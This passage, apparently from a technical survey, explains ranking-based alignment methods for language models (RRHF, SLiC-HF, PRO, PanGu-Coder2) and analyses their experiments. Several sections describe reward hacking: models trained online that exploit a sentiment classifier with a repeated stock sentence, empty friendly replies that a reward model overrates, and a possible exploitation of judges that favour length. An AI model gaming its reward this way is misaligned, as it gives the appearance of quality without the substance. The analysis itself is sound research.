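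These RRHF runs used diverse beam search. With ordinary beam search, Alpaca trained with RRHF reached −1.03, the same as PPO. Best-of-4 sampling from Alpaca before RRHF training gave −0.97, so RRHF achieved most of that improvement while generating a single response. A second round of RRHF, on new responses from the trained model, reached −0.96.

SFT on the preferred replies lowered Alpaca's score on this measure, and the model still scored below the original Alpaca after RRHF. The original Alpaca's own replies already scored higher than the preferred replies.

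LLaMA gained the most, but the perplexity of its text, measured by a separate GPT-2 model, rose from 20.78 to 67.12, which suggests that the text had become odd. With ordinary beam search, the perplexity was 17.03 and the reward was higher, at −1.27. LLaMA had no instruction tuning, so forcing its samples to differ may have produced a lot of poor text.

The PPO baseline might have scored higher with better tuning. Its settings came from trlX, an open-source training library, where they were used for a different model with 6 billion parameters, and the runs apparently updated only part of the network.

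Human annotators also compared RRHF's responses with PPO's, giving RRHF 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses (28, 52 and 20 in an earlier version of the paper). Both results are consistent with no difference between the methods. RRHF did much better against the preferred replies in the dataset, winning about 60 comparisons in 100. Annotators also compared the first and second rounds of RRHF, calling about nine pairs in ten a tie and preferring the second round in the rest. Two annotators judging the same pair gave the same verdict only 57.7% of the time, though they directly contradicted each other in just 15.6% of cases.

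Yuan and colleagues observe that RRHF replies contain more detail, but one of their examples shows why detail is a poor guide to quality. A user who has just learned that vinegar whitens clothes mentions using Clorox as well. In the dataset, the assistant replies that Clorox is more toxic and harmful than vinegar. Mixing bleach with vinegar releases chlorine gas, but the RRHF model replies that Clorox is fine too, explains that it is a brand of bleach, and suggests baking soda.

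RRHF had a clearer advantage over PPO in ordering existing responses, where it raised Alpaca's accuracy from 45% to 62%. This is expected, because RRHF trains directly on such orderings and the training set included pairs from the same dataset. The reward model's errors probably limited the language model's improvement.

### Learning to match the best sample

The choice of responses had a large effect on the final reward. All the runs in this table started from Alpaca. The second column gives the average score of the training responses, and the third gives the average score of the best response to each prompt.

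| Training responses | Average response | Best response | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset replies only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca's own, diverse beam search | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Dataset replies and beam search | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Dataset replies and diverse beam search | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| The same, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| The same, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

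In the first four rows, the trained model's reward is close to that of the best training response and well above the average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns to do in one attempt what best-of-$n$ sampling does in $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\, r(x,y_i)\Big]$$

The same held for LLaMA, whose training responses under diverse beam search averaged −2.18 with a best of −1.27. The trained model scored −1.34.

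Training on the dataset replies alone gave −1.31 whether it started from LLaMA or the fine-tuned Alpaca, so the responses mattered more than the starting point. That score was worse than Alpaca's before the training. Adding responses generated from Alpaca by diverse beam search raised the result to −1.02, because the best of the six responses was much better than the best of the original two. Repeating the process with responses from the newly trained model raised it to −0.96 and then −0.94.

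However, the approximation fails in the later rounds. The gap between the trained model and its best training response grew from 0.07 in the first round to 0.19 in the second and 0.29 in the third, as the responses improved faster than the model learned from them. The comparison is also slightly inexact in every round, because the reward model scored only the first turn of each test response but the whole of each training response.

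### How much the ranking loss contributes

RRHF always runs SFT on the best response, and that alone might explain its success. Yuan and colleagues tested this by removing the ranking loss from the beam search run, and Alpaca's reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Since Alpaca started at −1.18, SFT on the best response accounted for 0.04 of the improvement and the ranking loss for the other 0.11. This was a single comparison on one model, scored by the same reward model that ranked the training data.

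A newer test found a much smaller contribution. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, to add and subtract long chains of large numbers. They used a variant of RRHF that multiplies each pair's loss by $\sigma(r_j - r_i)$, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts about half as much as one with a large gap. The model generated eight solutions to each problem and also judged which were better.

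On hard problems, where at most a quarter of the model's solutions were correct, SFT on all correct solutions raised accuracy from 10.63% to 30.19%, and the RRHF variant raised it to 39.75%. Nearly all of the extra gain came from training on only the best solution. Adding the ranking loss to that training improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points at the best weight, 0.01, and lowered it at weights of 0.5 or more. The original RRHF uses a weight of 1.

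When Hiss and colleagues also removed the SFT term and kept the ranking loss, accuracy fell to 6.69%, below that of the untrained model. As with BRIO, the ranking loss alone did not keep the model's output usable.

The two ablations are hard to compare. Arithmetic has a correct answer, so SFT on a correct solution already teaches most of what matters, whereas a chat reply can be better or worse in many ways. The small Qwen model was also an unreliable judge, since its rankings agreed only weakly with those of a 30-billion-parameter model. A better judge might have made the ranking loss more useful. Still, the result is a good reason to include SFT on the best response as a baseline in any test of RRHF, and to tune the weight.

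### Wombat

Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to train a general chat model, Wombat, without the Helpful and Harmless data or its reward model. They took the 52,000 prompts from Alpaca's training set and collected five responses to each: two from ChatGPT, one from OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-003, one from LLaMA and one from Alpaca. ChatGPT then rated every response from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of these four ratings was the response's score. This produced usable scores for 46,000 prompts. Training Alpaca on this data took at most four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

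PPO could not use this data directly because it learns from responses generated by the model being trained. RRHF only has to compute the likelihood of each response, so it can use good examples from a strong model and bad ones from a weak model. But ChatGPT wrote two of the five candidates and scored all of them, so Wombat was largely learning ChatGPT's style and preferences.

The sample replies in the paper are fluent but unreliable. The model's introduction to wombats placed them in New Zealand as well as Australia. When prompted to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer directly, the model gave the answer in its second sentence.

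### When the model generates its own training data

The experiments above all used responses prepared before training. Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling responses from the model during training, as PPO does. On the Helpful and Harmless dataset, the mean reward rose to 0.34, compared with −1.24 for the replies that human raters preferred, but the model's replies became friendly and empty. The reward model overrated this kind of text. Adding a KL penalty fixed the problem.

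The same failure is easier to see in a smaller experiment, in which a GPT-2 model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. SFT alone gave a reward of 0.539, and RRHF on responses prepared in advance gave 0.861. With online sampling and no KL penalty, the model reached 0.990 by ending review after review with the sentence "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone."

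All four RRHF models, including the one that repeated itself, had a perplexity of about 32.08, so perplexity was evidently insensitive to what they wrote. With a KL penalty, RRHF's reward fell to 0.635, close to PPO's 0.626 with the same penalty. Most of RRHF's apparent advantage over SFT had come from exploiting the classifier.

Training on fixed responses somewhat limits how far the model can exploit the reward model's errors, because it learns to approach the best response it has seen and can't go far beyond the errors already made in scoring those responses. Online sampling removes that limit. Each update can produce text that scores higher for the wrong reasons, and the next update then trains on that text. Adding a KL penalty to address this gives up much of RRHF's simplicity, because online RRHF then needs the language model, the reward model and the reference model during training,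 which are three of the four models PPO uses.

This failure also weakens the evidence from the main experiments, in which one reward model both ranked the training responses and graded the final models. PPO optimised the same reward model, so the comparison is a reasonable test of which method raises that score more. It is much weaker evidence of which method produces better replies. The human comparison is better evidence of this, but it covered only 100 pairs and found no clear difference.

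Later results with a separate judge were less favourable. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's replies with those of a fixed baseline. According to figures collected in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate, corrected for length, was 37.9% after RRHF and 48.2% after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a pairwise method that measures likelihoods against a reference model.

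RRHF can also perform badly when the ranking is wrong. Hiss and colleagues trained their Qwen model on school mathematics problems that it already solved every time, so the rankings compared only the quality of correct solutions. The model's own rankings slightly disagreed with those of the stronger judge. Training on the model's rankings with the RRHF variant reduced accuracy from 67.83% to 55.43%, while DPO with the same judge gave 69.34%. Hiss and colleagues suggest that RRHF was more vulnerable to ranking errors because it fits the order of all eight solutions, whereas DPO used only the best and the worst. DPO's reference model may also have kept the trained model closer to its starting point. With the stronger judge's rankings, the RRHF variant raised accuracy to 70.29%, though DPO reached 75.52%.

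### PanGu-Coder2: ranking by unit tests

Responses can be ranked more objectively in programming, since a computer can run the code. In *PanGu-Coder2* (July 2023), Shen, Zhang and colleagues adapted RRHF to code. They called their version RRTF (Rank Responses to align Test & Teacher Feedback) and applied it to StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters.

They began with about 20,000 programming exercises and had a language model rewrite them repeatedly into harder ones. After filtering, 68,000 problems with solutions remained. For each problem they collected one solution from StarCoder, the "student", and one from a stronger "teacher" model. They then ran both against unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for known inputs. Solutions that did not compile scored lowest, followed by those that crashed, those that passed some tests, and those that passed them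 all. If both solutions scored the same, they ranked the teacher's higher. If the student's scored higher, they discarded the problem.

The ranking loss is RRHF's for a single pair, multiplied by the difference in score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = (r_{\text{tea}} - r_{\text{stu}})\, \max\big(0,\; \bar\ell_\theta(y_{\text{stu}} \mid x) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_{\text{tea}} \mid x)\big)$$

A misordered pair therefore adds more to the loss when the teacher's program works and the student's does not compile than when both pass the tests. The second term is the SFT loss on the teacher's solution. Weighting pairs by their scores may not matter much. In the arithmetic experiments by Hiss and colleagues, removing their version of the weighting lowered accuracy only from 39.75% to 39.62%.

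Shen and colleagues compared the resulting model, PanGu-Coder2, with StarCoder and WizardCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on problems made harder in a similar way. The table shows how many problems each model solved in one attempt.

| Benchmark | Problems | StarCoder | WizardCoder | PanGu-Coder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 164 | 54 | 98 | 102 |
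| CoderEval (functions from real projects) | 230 | 87 | 77 | 88 |
| LeetCode (programming contest problems) | 300 | 33 | 58 | 72 |

PanGu-Coder2's 62.2% on HumanEval was a record for an open model at the time, though current models score far higher. It improved on StarCoder by a large margin on HumanEval and LeetCode, but solved just one more function on CoderEval. It solved four more HumanEval problems than WizardCoder.

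These results do not isolate the effect of ranking. Much of the gain may have come from the teacher, because its solution was always the preferred one and the SFT term trained the model to imitate it. Shen and colleagues do not report a run with the SFT term alone. The closest comparison is WizardCoder, which was trained on different data. The amount of data clearly mattered, since the HumanEval score rose from 51.2% to 62.2% when the same method used 68,000 training examples instead of 18,000.

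## SLiC-HF, May 2023: the SLiC loss on human preferences

SLiC-HF (SLiC with Human Feedback) keeps the loss from 2022 but ranks responses by human preference instead of by similarity to a target text. Zhao and colleagues at Google tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI had already published a large set of human comparisons for this task, along with summaries from a model trained on them with PPO, so Zhao's team could compare the ranking loss with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

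Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. They paid people to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, and published 64,832 of these comparisons. The summaries came from several OpenAI models and from the Reddit users themselves. The labels are noisy. On a subset of comparisons, the paid labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

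### The loss

For a preferred summary $y_w$, a dispreferred summary $y_l$ and a target $y_{\text{ref}}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \ell_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \ell_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda\, \ell_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is the rank loss, which did best of the four losses tested in 2022. The second term is the SFT loss on the target, weighted by $\lambda$. Zhao and colleagues chose it over the KL term because it is simple and does not require a second copy of the fine-tuned model in memory.

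The margin $\delta$ fell from 10 in 2022 to 1, so the hinge loss reaches zero once the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, instead of 22,000 times. The learning rate was also a tenth of its 2022 value.

The 2023 loss has no reference model and no normalisation, but later works use the name for other losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines SLiC-HF as a hinge loss on likelihoods measured against a reference model, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes SLiC as a hinge loss on normalised log-likelihoods.

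### Two ways to get pairs

The simpler version, SLiC-HF-direct, takes $y_w$ and $y_l$ straight from the human comparisons. It needs no reward model or sampling, so it is almost as easy to run as SFT. Its weakness is that other models wrote most of the summaries, and the model being trained might rarely produce anything like them.

The other version, SLiC-HF-sample-rank, uses the human comparisons to train a judge. The fine-tuned model then writes eight summaries of each post in the SFT training set, and the judge decides which are better. Zhao and colleagues tried two judges, both built from T5-XXL, a pretrained Google model with 11 billion parameters:

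- The reward model reads a post and one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad". The probability of "Good" is the summary's score.
- The ranking model reads a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B".

The ranking model matched 73.23% of held-out human choices, and the reward model matched 71.34%. The ranking model's task is closer to the labellers' task. To train the reward model, the researchers had to label every preferred summary "Good" and every other summary "Bad", even when both summaries in a pair were decent or both were poor.

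Because the ranking model compares only two summaries at a time, the eight summaries go through a knockout tournament. The first round leaves four summaries, the second leaves two, and the final picks the best. This takes seven calls to the ranking model and yields seven training pairs, compared with the 28 pairs in a full ranking of eight. Every summary except the winner appears once as the worse response, and the winner appears three times as the better one.

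The later rounds may add little. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a full tournament with its first round alone, using DPO's logistic loss. With eight samples, the full tournament raised the win rate according to the ranking model from 88.6% to 90.7%, but the win rates according to a separate judge were nearly identical (68.5% and 68.6%).

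### Ranking compared with more fine-tuning

The main experiment trained T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. The table shows how often the 11B ranking model chose the trained model's summary over the one written by the post's author. The post authors' summaries averaged 27.1 words.

| Training | Regularisation target | Words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further SFT on preferred summaries from the human data | – | 31.2 | 51.7% |
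| Further SFT on best of eight, chosen by reward model | – | 27.7 | 63.2% |
| Further SFT on best of eight, chosen by ranking model | – | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | Author's summary | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, reward model | Author's summary | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, reward model | Best of eight | 38.6 | 83.5% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, ranking model | Author's summary | 38.0 | 86.2% |
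| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, ranking model | Best of eight | 37.5 | 85.5% |

This was the best-controlled early test of what a ranking loss adds to SFT. Further SFT on the best of eight summaries reached 65.4%. SLiC-HF reached 85.5% when it added the hinge loss to SFT on summaries chosen the same way. Both runs started from the same model and used the same judge, so the extra 20 points came mostly from the hinge loss, which also trains the model on the seven summaries that lost. The learning rate may have differed too, since the paper gives a much higher one for ordinary fine-tuning than for SLiC-HF.

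The gap is similar on the human data. Further SFT on the preferred summaries reached 51.7%, perhaps because some were merely the better of two poor summaries, while SLiC-HF-direct reached 82.9% using the same comparisons.

Regularising towards the best of the model's own summaries worked about as well as regularising towards the author's, so sample-rank can also train on prompts that have no target text.

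The 11B ranking model also labelled the training pairs for the strongest runs, and RRHF's main experiments have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues, who included most of the SLiC-HF researchers, later repeated the comparison with two more judges. One was a different reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and the other was PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model prompted with a few example judgements. They also added the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The table gives win rates against the target text.

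| Task | Training | Ranking model | Second reward model | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | SFT on best sample | 74.8% | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| | SLiC direct | 86.9% | 79.8% | 60.5% |
| | SLiC sample-rank | 90.2% | 80.2% | 67.3% |
| Dialogue | SFT on best sample | 58.2% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| | SLiC direct | 36.0% | 27.6% | 15.7% |
| | SLiC sample-rank | 80.8% | 54.6% | 30.7% |

Sample-rank beat SFT on the best sample under every judge, so its advantage was not just an artefact of the ranking model. But under the independent judge, its win rate on Reddit summaries was 67%, not 90%, and its lead on dialogue was about six points, not 23. Liu and colleagues also saw signs that training with the plain hinge loss had exploited the ranking model on the Reddit task.

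The direct version did much worse on dialogue, where it lost to SFT on the best sample under all three judges. Its strong result on Reddit summaries is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on other tasks.

These runs used a margin of 20 and left out the regularisation term because it made no clear difference. On Reddit summaries, PaLM 2-L's win rate stayed between 67.3% and 67.8% for regularisation weights from 0 to 500. The result at 500 is surprising, because the SFT term should outweigh the hinge loss there and pull the model back towards its starting point. The run with no regularisation produced usable summaries, unlike BRIO without its SFT term.

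### What human raters preferred

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. Three raters judged each set, and the majority decided which summary was best.

| | Author | SFT | Further SFT on best of eight | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Judged factual | 94.2% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

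The preference for SLiC-HF is large enough to be convincing even with 100 posts. The paper also describes SLiC-HF as the most factual model, but its lead over SFT is about five judgements out of roughly 300. Further SFT improved average quality, but its summaries were chosen as best no more often than those from plain SFT. Choosing only the best of four summaries doesn't record which one came second.

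To compare SLiC-HF with PPO, the researchers used the summaries that OpenAI had published from its PPO model of about 6 billion parameters. They did not train their own because they considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly.

| 770M T5 model | Words | OpenAI's 6B model | Words | Raters preferring T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.7 | SFT | 24.6 | 56% |
| SLiC-HF with reward model | 38.4 | PPO | 33.0 | 56% |
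| SLiC-HF with ranking model | 36.9 | PPO | 33.0 | 66% |

Only the 66% result is statistically significant. The T5 model had already won 56% of comparisons before either model was trained on preferences, so the second row suggests that SLiC-HF with a reward model improved its starting model about as much as PPO had improved OpenAI's. The ranking model may explain the better result in the third row.

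However, the test compares whole systems, which differ in architecture, size and pretraining as well as training method. The small T5 model also relied on a judge with 11 billion parameters, although the judge was only about as accurate as OpenAI's 6B reward model. Zhao and colleagues report that smaller T5 judges did not train reliably.

### Longer summaries

SLiC-HF made summaries about 60% longer, from an average of 24 words to about 38. PPO had a similar effect. OpenAI's post on *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that its labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that its models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their largest PPO model and SFT.

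A judge trained on such labels can exaggerate the preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The T5 judges were trained on the same comparisons and may well have the same bias. If they do, some of SLiC-HF's 86% win rate comes from the length of its summaries.

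To control for length in the human ratings, Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the author's summary and compared average quality within each group. SLiC-HF still did better than SFT and further SFT, so length does not explain the whole improvement. SLiC-HF and PPO had similar results after controlling for length, which weakens the claim that SLiC-HF with the ranking model was better.

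A more serious problem with the direct version was that its summaries kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length, even though its loss fell as expected. Sample-rank converged reliably. The direct version's 82.9% result comes from a checkpoint selected with the ranking model, before the summaries had grown too long. In this experiment, the direct version therefore needed a ranking model to decide when to stop, though not for the training itself.

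Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause was training on summaries unlike the model's own. The loss may also contribute, because when the preferred summary is the longer one, the model can increase that summary's lead by becoming less likely to stop early, which makes all longer texts more likely. But sample-rank uses the same loss and did not have the problem, so the source of the pairs evidently matters. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later found that DPO also made responses much longer, and linked this to text outside the model's training distribution.

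### Scale and cost

The next experiment increased either the size of the model or the number of summaries it sampled per post. The 11B ranking model again evaluated the results.

| Training | Parameters | Samples per post | Words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 770M | – | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| SFT | 11B | – | 24.1 | 62.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 770M | 8 | 38.0 | 86.2% |
| SLiC-HF | 770M | 64 | 40.5 | 86.4% |
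| SLiC-HF | 11B | 8 | 36.9 | 96.1% |

According to this judge, SLiC-HF improved the small model far more than a fourteenfold increase in size did. The 11B result is harder to interpret because human raters did not assess that model, and its 96% score could partly reflect exploitation of a familiar judge.

Sampling 64 summaries instead of eight made almost no difference here, though it may have helped more than the ranking model's scores showed. When Liu and colleagues made the same change with DPO's loss and a full tournament, the win rate rose by only half a point as judged by the ranking model, but from 68.6% to 71.1% as judged by PaLM 2-L.

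The paper's last comparison concerns cost. If the model being trained has $p$ parameters, the requirements are as follows.

| | PPO | SLiC-HF-sample-rank | SLiC-HF-direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | Reward, value, SFT | Ranking | None |
| Summaries generated | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Parameters in memory during training | $4p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Parameters updated per step | $2p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
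| Parallel generation | Within a batch | Whole training set | – |

SLiC-HF generates about as many summaries as PPO but can do so faster. PPO updates the model after every batch (512 summaries in OpenAI's runs), and the next batch must wait for the update. Sample-rank generates all its summaries from one fixed model, so many machines can work in parallel, and each can encode a post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries. In later experiments by Liu and colleagues, which sampled 64 responses to each prompt, sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time.

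The $4p$ figure assumes that all four PPO models are the same size, as they were at OpenAI. The $p$ figure for sample-rank leaves out the judge, which runs before this stage. In the main experiment the judge was 14 times the size of the model it helped to train, so training and running the judge needed the most memory. Sample-rank does save memory when the judge and the model are of similar size, and the direct version saves memory at any size. Zhao and colleagues give no measured training times for either method.

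The SLiC-HF paper also suggests that its method learns from a cleaner signal than PPO, because it can avoid the errors that come from judging a partly written summary, which is difficult even for people, and from turning pairwise judgements into single scores. The paper conjectures that dropping the value model helps, but does not test this. Pairwise judging has some support, since the ranking model gave a win rate two to four points higher than the reward model. This advantage is not exclusive to ranking losses, however, as Liu and colleagues later derived single scores from a pairwise model by comparing every response with the same baseline response.

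## PRO, June 2023: a softmax over the whole ranking

SLiC-HF and RRHF compare responses two at a time, even when they have a longer ranking to learn from. PRO compares each response with all the worse ones at once. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the reward model in RLHF. The researchers, at Peking University and Alibaba, attributed RLHF's complexity and instability to its use of a reward model and PPO, so they tried to teach the language model the human comparisons directly. DPO had appeared a month earlier with a similar aim, but the two groups worked independently. A revised version of the PRO paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in March 2024.

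*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* later introduced another method abbreviated PRO. It modifies DPO and has no direct connection with the PRO described here.

### From a pair to a whole ranking

PRO scores a response by its per-token log-likelihood, as RRHF does. With two responses, the derivation starts by putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's:

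$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}}{e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y_1 \mid x)} + e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}}$$

Exponentiating a per-token log-likelihood gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. If the better response has a mean of 0.6 and the worse one 0.4, the formula gives a probability of 60%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the logistic loss.

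The next step adds more responses to the denominator. For $n$ responses ranked from $y_1$ (best) to $y_n$ (worst), the probability of picking the best one is

$$P(y_1 \succ \{y_2, \dots, y_n\} \mid x) = \frac{e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y_i \mid x)}}$$

The softmax loss is the negative logarithm of this share. It has the same form as InfoNCE, a contrastive learning loss that trains a network to pick the one matching item out of a set. A third response with a mean of 0.2 would lower the best response's share from 60% to 50%.

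This contrast ignores the order of the other responses. PRO therefore removes the best response and repeats the contrast with the second-best against those below it, and so on until only the worst is left. Multiplying the probabilities and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y_k \mid x)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y_i \mid x)}}$$

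The product of these probabilities is the ranking's probability under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard statistical model in which a person ranks items by repeatedly picking the best one left. In the example, the second contrast gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. The whole ranking then has a probability of one third and a loss of 1.10.

Training raises the score of the best response and lowers that of the worst. For a response in the middle, the contrasts in which it is the worse one lower its score, and the contrast in which it is the better one raises it. These effects at least partly offset each other, and in this example they cancel exactly for the middle response.

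Unlike RRHF, PRO keeps pushing the scores of responses further apart even when they are already in the right order. PRO's scores also cover a narrow range because they are averages over tokens. If the better response's mean token probability stayed at 0.6, the worse one's would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.07 to raise the first pair's probability from 60% to 90%. Text that improbable is far from what the model would normally write, so the ranking loss alone can change the model a lot.

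Song and colleagues call PRO more data-efficient than a reward model because a ranking of $n$ responses needs only $n-1$ contrasts instead of $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The advantage is smaller than it appears because both approaches use the same ranking and need to run the network only once per response, which takes most of the compute.

"Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment" also argues that as $n$ approaches infinity, the ranking would cover every possible response and the model would be perfectly aligned with human preferences. No one could collect such a ranking, and even with one, the model would not necessarily produce the top-ranked response most often, because the loss orders responses by their average log-probability per token, while the model generates them according to their total probability.

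### The SFT term and its weight

The full objective adds the SFT loss on the best response to keep the text fluent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_1), \qquad \lambda = 0.05\,(n-1)^2$$

The weight on the SFT loss is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three, 0.45 for four and 0.8 for five. It grows faster than the number of contrasts, so longer rankings put relatively more emphasis on imitating the best response. Even the smallest weight is substantial because the SFT loss as printed, like RRHF's, is a sum over tokens. For a 100-token response, a weight of 0.05 on the sum equals a weight of 5 on the per-token average.

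Both terms are differentiable, so PRO can train a pretrained model in a single stage, without RLHF's separate round of SFT. It uses no reference model.

### A temperature based on reward gaps

The basic loss treats every lower-ranked response as equally wrong. Song and colleagues considered this unreasonable when a reward model gives two responses almost the same score. The model should then push the slightly worse response down a little and a much worse one down a lot. They therefore divided each score in a contrast by a temperature, a number that controls how strongly differences count:

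$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp\big(\bar\ell_\theta(y_k \mid x)/\mathcal{T}_k^k\big)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp\big(\bar\ell_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\mathcal{T}_k^i\big)}$$

$$\mathcal{T}_k^i = \frac{1}{r_\phi(x,y_k) - r_\phi(x,y_i)} \;\text{ for } i > k, \qquad \mathcal{T}_k^k = \min_{i>k} \mathcal{T}_k^i$$

Dividing by $\mathcal{T}_k^i$ is the same as multiplying by the reward gap between $y_k$ and $y_i$, so a wider gap lowers the temperature and strengthens the penalty. Song and colleagues give the better response the lowest temperature in its contrast to keep the numerator and denominator in balance.

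With only two responses, the temperature multiplies the difference between their scores by the reward gap. With three or more, the scores in one contrast can have different multipliers, so the loss no longer depends only on differences between likelihoods.

The temperature also gives the reward model a larger role. Basic PRO can learn from human rankings alone, but this version needs a numerical score for every response. It therefore depends on the scale of those scores, which RRHF was designed to ignore.

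### Reward with two and three responses

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 161,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset also used in RRHF's main experiments, and tested it on the prompts from about 8,550 other pairs. In two further settings, they added a third response, from either Alpaca or ChatGPT, and ranked all three with a reward model.

A separate reward model then graded the trained models. This improves on RRHF's main experiments, which used one reward model for both training and grading, though two reward models can still share errors. The table gives mean reward on the test prompts.

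| Training responses | SFT on best response | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | 48.83 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Those two and one from Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Those two and one from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

With two responses, RRHF scored 52.25, about three points below PRO. With a third response, from ChatGPT, RRHF scored 4.85 points below PRO and slightly below SFT on the best response.

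PRO beat SFT by 6.52 points with two responses, by 1.06 when Alpaca's response was added and by 4.14 when ChatGPT's was added instead. DPO beat PRO by half a point in the Alpaca setting, but the results table has no error bars, so such a small difference is only weak evidence that DPO was better there.

Better training responses raised the reward more than the choice of loss did. SFT's reward rose from 48.83, the lowest in the table, to 63.83 when ChatGPT's responses were available. Switching from SFT to PRO on the same data added another 4.14 points, which gave the highest reward in the table.

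Some of that 15-point gain may also come from a change in how SFT's training response was selected. SFT trained on the response a human had chosen in the two-response setting, but on the response the reward model scored highest in the other settings. Training on the reward model's top choice probably helps on a test graded by another reward model.

Adding a third response from Alpaca raised PRO's reward from 48.51 to 54.38 on the basic helpfulness prompts but barely changed it on the harmlessness prompts (from 62.96 to 62.60), probably because Alpaca had learned to follow instructions but had little training in refusing harmful ones. Using ChatGPT's responses instead raised the reward to 64.78 on the helpfulness prompts and 73.08 on the harmlessness prompts.

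Song and colleagues report that a model trained with PRO on ChatGPT's responses earned a reward similar to ChatGPT's own, although it had only 7 billion parameters. Models trained with RRHF also scored close to the best response in their training data. A similar reward on these dialogues is not evidence that the small model had ChatGPT's wider abilities.

Song and colleagues say RRHF did worse on the longer rankings because comparing pairs misses differences across the whole ranking. The results give little support for this, since DPO also compares pairs and it beat PRO in the Alpaca setting. A simpler possibility is that RRHF stops separating two responses once they are in the right order.

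### Longer and more varied rankings

The researchers next added one, two or three responses to each original pair, making rankings of up to five. In some runs the added responses all came from Alpaca, and in others they all came from ChatGPT. A third group of runs used a mix of Alpaca, ChatGPT and Curie, an OpenAI model of about 6.7 billion parameters whose responses were weaker than those of the other two. The researchers varied the order in which they added the three sources, and used the reward model to sort every ranking.

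Longer rankings generally gave higher rewards, but the effect depended on which model wrote the responses. Adding one response from Alpaca brought most of the available gain, and a second and third added little. Each extra response from ChatGPT continued to raise rewards.

Variety also seemed to matter. Adding one response from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie was the weaker model. Song and colleagues suggest that a model learns more about what to avoid from diverse bad examples. Adding three responses, one from each source, worked nearly as well as adding three from ChatGPT.

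The comparison between Curie and Alpaca is the most informative, because replacing an Alpaca response with a Curie one should not usually improve the best response in the ranking. In most of the other comparisons, a longer ranking also gave the SFT term a better response to imitate, because the best response tends to improve with more samples. The SFT weight also rose from 0.05 to 0.8, so the gains can't be attributed to ranking length alone.

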